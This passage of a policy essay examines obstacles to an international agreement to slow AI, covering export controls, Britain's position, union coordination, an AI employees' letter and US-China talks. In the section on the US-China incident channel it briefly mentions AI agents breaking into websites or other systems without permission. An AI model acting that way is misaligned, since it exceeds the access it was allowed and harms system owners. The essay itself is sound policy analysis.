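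People who want an agreement accept part of this argument. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. That is a good reason not to rely on an American pause, but also a reason to seek an agreement with China. Warner's remark about the genie goes further, suggesting that nobody could stop the technology even if both governments tried.

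Another reply is that a country gains nothing by being first to build a model it can't control. This is convincing about misalignment but less so about misuse. Someone whose main fear is a Chinese cyberattack has reason to want the United States to stay ahead, and may accept a somewhat higher risk of losing control of AI to keep that lead.

It's also unclear how large the American lead is. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in making its own AI chips. This could be true even if Chinese models are only months behind, because Chinese developers can train on American chips. A short American pause would be less risky if the United States could keep those chips from them. The export ban in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill could serve that purpose.

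Fetterman and Warner were talking more about national power than jobs, but the argument that "China will build it instead" may also persuade voters who care mainly about local work. Those voters may have the wrong country in mind, since American companies that couldn't build at home would be more likely to take their chips to a country like Malaysia than to China.

The argument matters in Congress because two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve a formal treaty. Supporters would need many Republican votes, and they haven't yet persuaded some prominent Democrats.

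### Export controls

The United States already limits other countries' computing power through export controls. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to get American licenses for the most advanced AI chips, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Chinese companies had been using data centers in Southeast Asia to train models on such chips. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the new rules also restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers.

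These export controls probably slow down Chinese developers, but they don't necessarily reduce the world's total computing power. If American companies want more chips than they can get, a chip that can't go to Malaysia may go to Texas instead. The controls could then create more work for American electricians, so construction unions might welcome them, as they would few other restrictions on computing power. Malaysian builders would lose the work, and catastrophic risk might not fall.

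American companies lose some sales because of the controls. Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, is the most advanced that China can buy with a license, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own. Controls can also affect AI models, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models entirely for several weeks that year to comply with them.

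China's effort to make its own chips could be a serious problem for a future agreement. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could track new chips because so few companies make them. If export controls push China to build a separate supply chain, inspectors will have more factories to watch and will depend more on China's cooperation.

Export controls can also intensify a race, depending on what a government uses them for. Bessent argues that keeping American laboratories ahead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chinese officials who hear this have good reason to speed up. Under the MIRI draft, a country could get chips by joining the agreement and accepting inspections. The current American controls don't offer China better chips in return for limiting AI, so they give it little reason to accept limits.

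### Countries with few AI companies

Britain has few AI companies, but LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* argued in April 2026 that it still has something to lose from opposing AI. The essay takes the extreme risks of AI seriously, predicts that the backlash will grow, and praises American politicians such as Sanders for responding to voters' concerns. But it says that treating AI as a harm to be resisted "just doesn't work for a country like the UK".

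The essay argues that Britain's service economy depends heavily on American technology investment. If Britain limited AI development or shut out large technology companies, it could miss the economic benefits and lose influence over the important decisions made in Washington and San Francisco. The essay instead recommends spreading the gains from AI and protecting workers from labor market shocks.

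LabourList writes about investment and influence and doesn't say that limits would reduce jobs, but a British union could easily read it that way. If an American company canceled an office in Manchester because of a British law, the city would lose jobs, while the company's laboratory in California would keep building models that could still replace British clerks.

This is a strong argument against Britain acting alone, but a weak one against an international agreement. In the two-country example, a country that gained only 20,000 jobs from building would prefer an agreement once it expected AI to displace more than 20,000 workers. Smaller countries might therefore be easier to recruit than the United States, but they would have less say. Under the MIRI draft, only the United States and China would at first sit on the council that runs the agreement.

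### Would unions demand a ban together?

Sterri and Skjelbred's plan depends on labor movements pressing governments in many countries to sign and enforce a ban. International union federations do take positions on AI, but mostly on its use at work. In 2017, UNI Global Union, a federation of service-sector unions, published ten principles for ethical AI. They included human control, shared benefits, global bodies to govern AI and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. So a federation can agree to demand a ban, but none of these principles would stop a company from training a more capable general-purpose model, and there is little sign that any large federation has since called for a measure that would.

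One obstacle is that unions would have to agree at home first. The AFL-CIO could not endorse a data center moratorium without a fight with its construction unions. An international federation would face the same dispute in many countries, and its construction members in one country could gain from restrictions in another. If Virginia stopped building data centers, electricians in Johor, Malaysia, might get some of the work.

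AI may give clerks in different countries a common interest. An American who processes insurance claims and a Filipino who does similar work for American insurers have often been rivals, because employers could move the work overseas. If AI can replace both of them, they both have reason to want it slowed down. This supports Sterri and Skjelbred's idea that fast automation could unite workers, though a shared interest doesn't give either group much power over an AI laboratory.

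China is a bigger problem for the plan because its only legal trade union federation answers to the Communist Party, so Chinese workers can't organize independently to press their government for a treaty. The government may still worry that large numbers of jobless graduates could cause unrest, but it could respond by restricting layoffs or creating public jobs while its laboratories continued to build stronger models.

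### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

AI company employees have come closer to a joint demand than the unions have. In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. A day later, the letter had 1,224 signatories and the endorsement of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

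The letter calls for the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but it doesn't yet call for anyone to slow down. Governments would need such tools before they could enforce a treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers only their technical feasibility and leaves out legal and commercial obstacles. Governments would also have to deal with those obstacles, including objections from people who would lose work.

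The letter begins with the possibility that AI companies will soon automate AI research. Its request to the government is about controlling the speed of that process and doesn't mention other people's jobs. The signatories may have wanted a narrow request, since their employers might have found a letter about layoffs much harder to endorse. But a union official would find little in the request meant for her members.

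In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI asked the laboratories to agree among themselves on how fast to proceed. Companies could do this sooner than governments could negotiate a treaty. But any company that refused to join could keep building, and the others would then have a reason to abandon the agreement.

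### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, whose cooperation matters most, have started to talk about AI. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, China announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. In November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

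The incident channel could be useful after something like the Hugging Face break-in. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the two sides might notify each other when an AI agent gets into websites or other systems without permission. Both governments would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the current relationship allows.

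Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But at the Asia-Pacific summit there, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for more international cooperation on AI, but mainly to share the technology more widely, including with developing countries. Neither leader has proposed a limit on training. The two were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

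None of this rules out a later agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest building up to their proposed agreement in stages, starting with measures that increase trust and transparency. An incident channel could be one of these measures. The next stages would be much harder because they would require inspectors in data centers and a stop to at least some training.

Jobs have come up at these summits, but mostly in connection with trade. In Shenzhen, Trump said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Public accounts of the AI agreements don't mention workers who might lose their jobs to AI. Either government could still raise the subject, since unemployment fits within a dialogue on risks and benefits.
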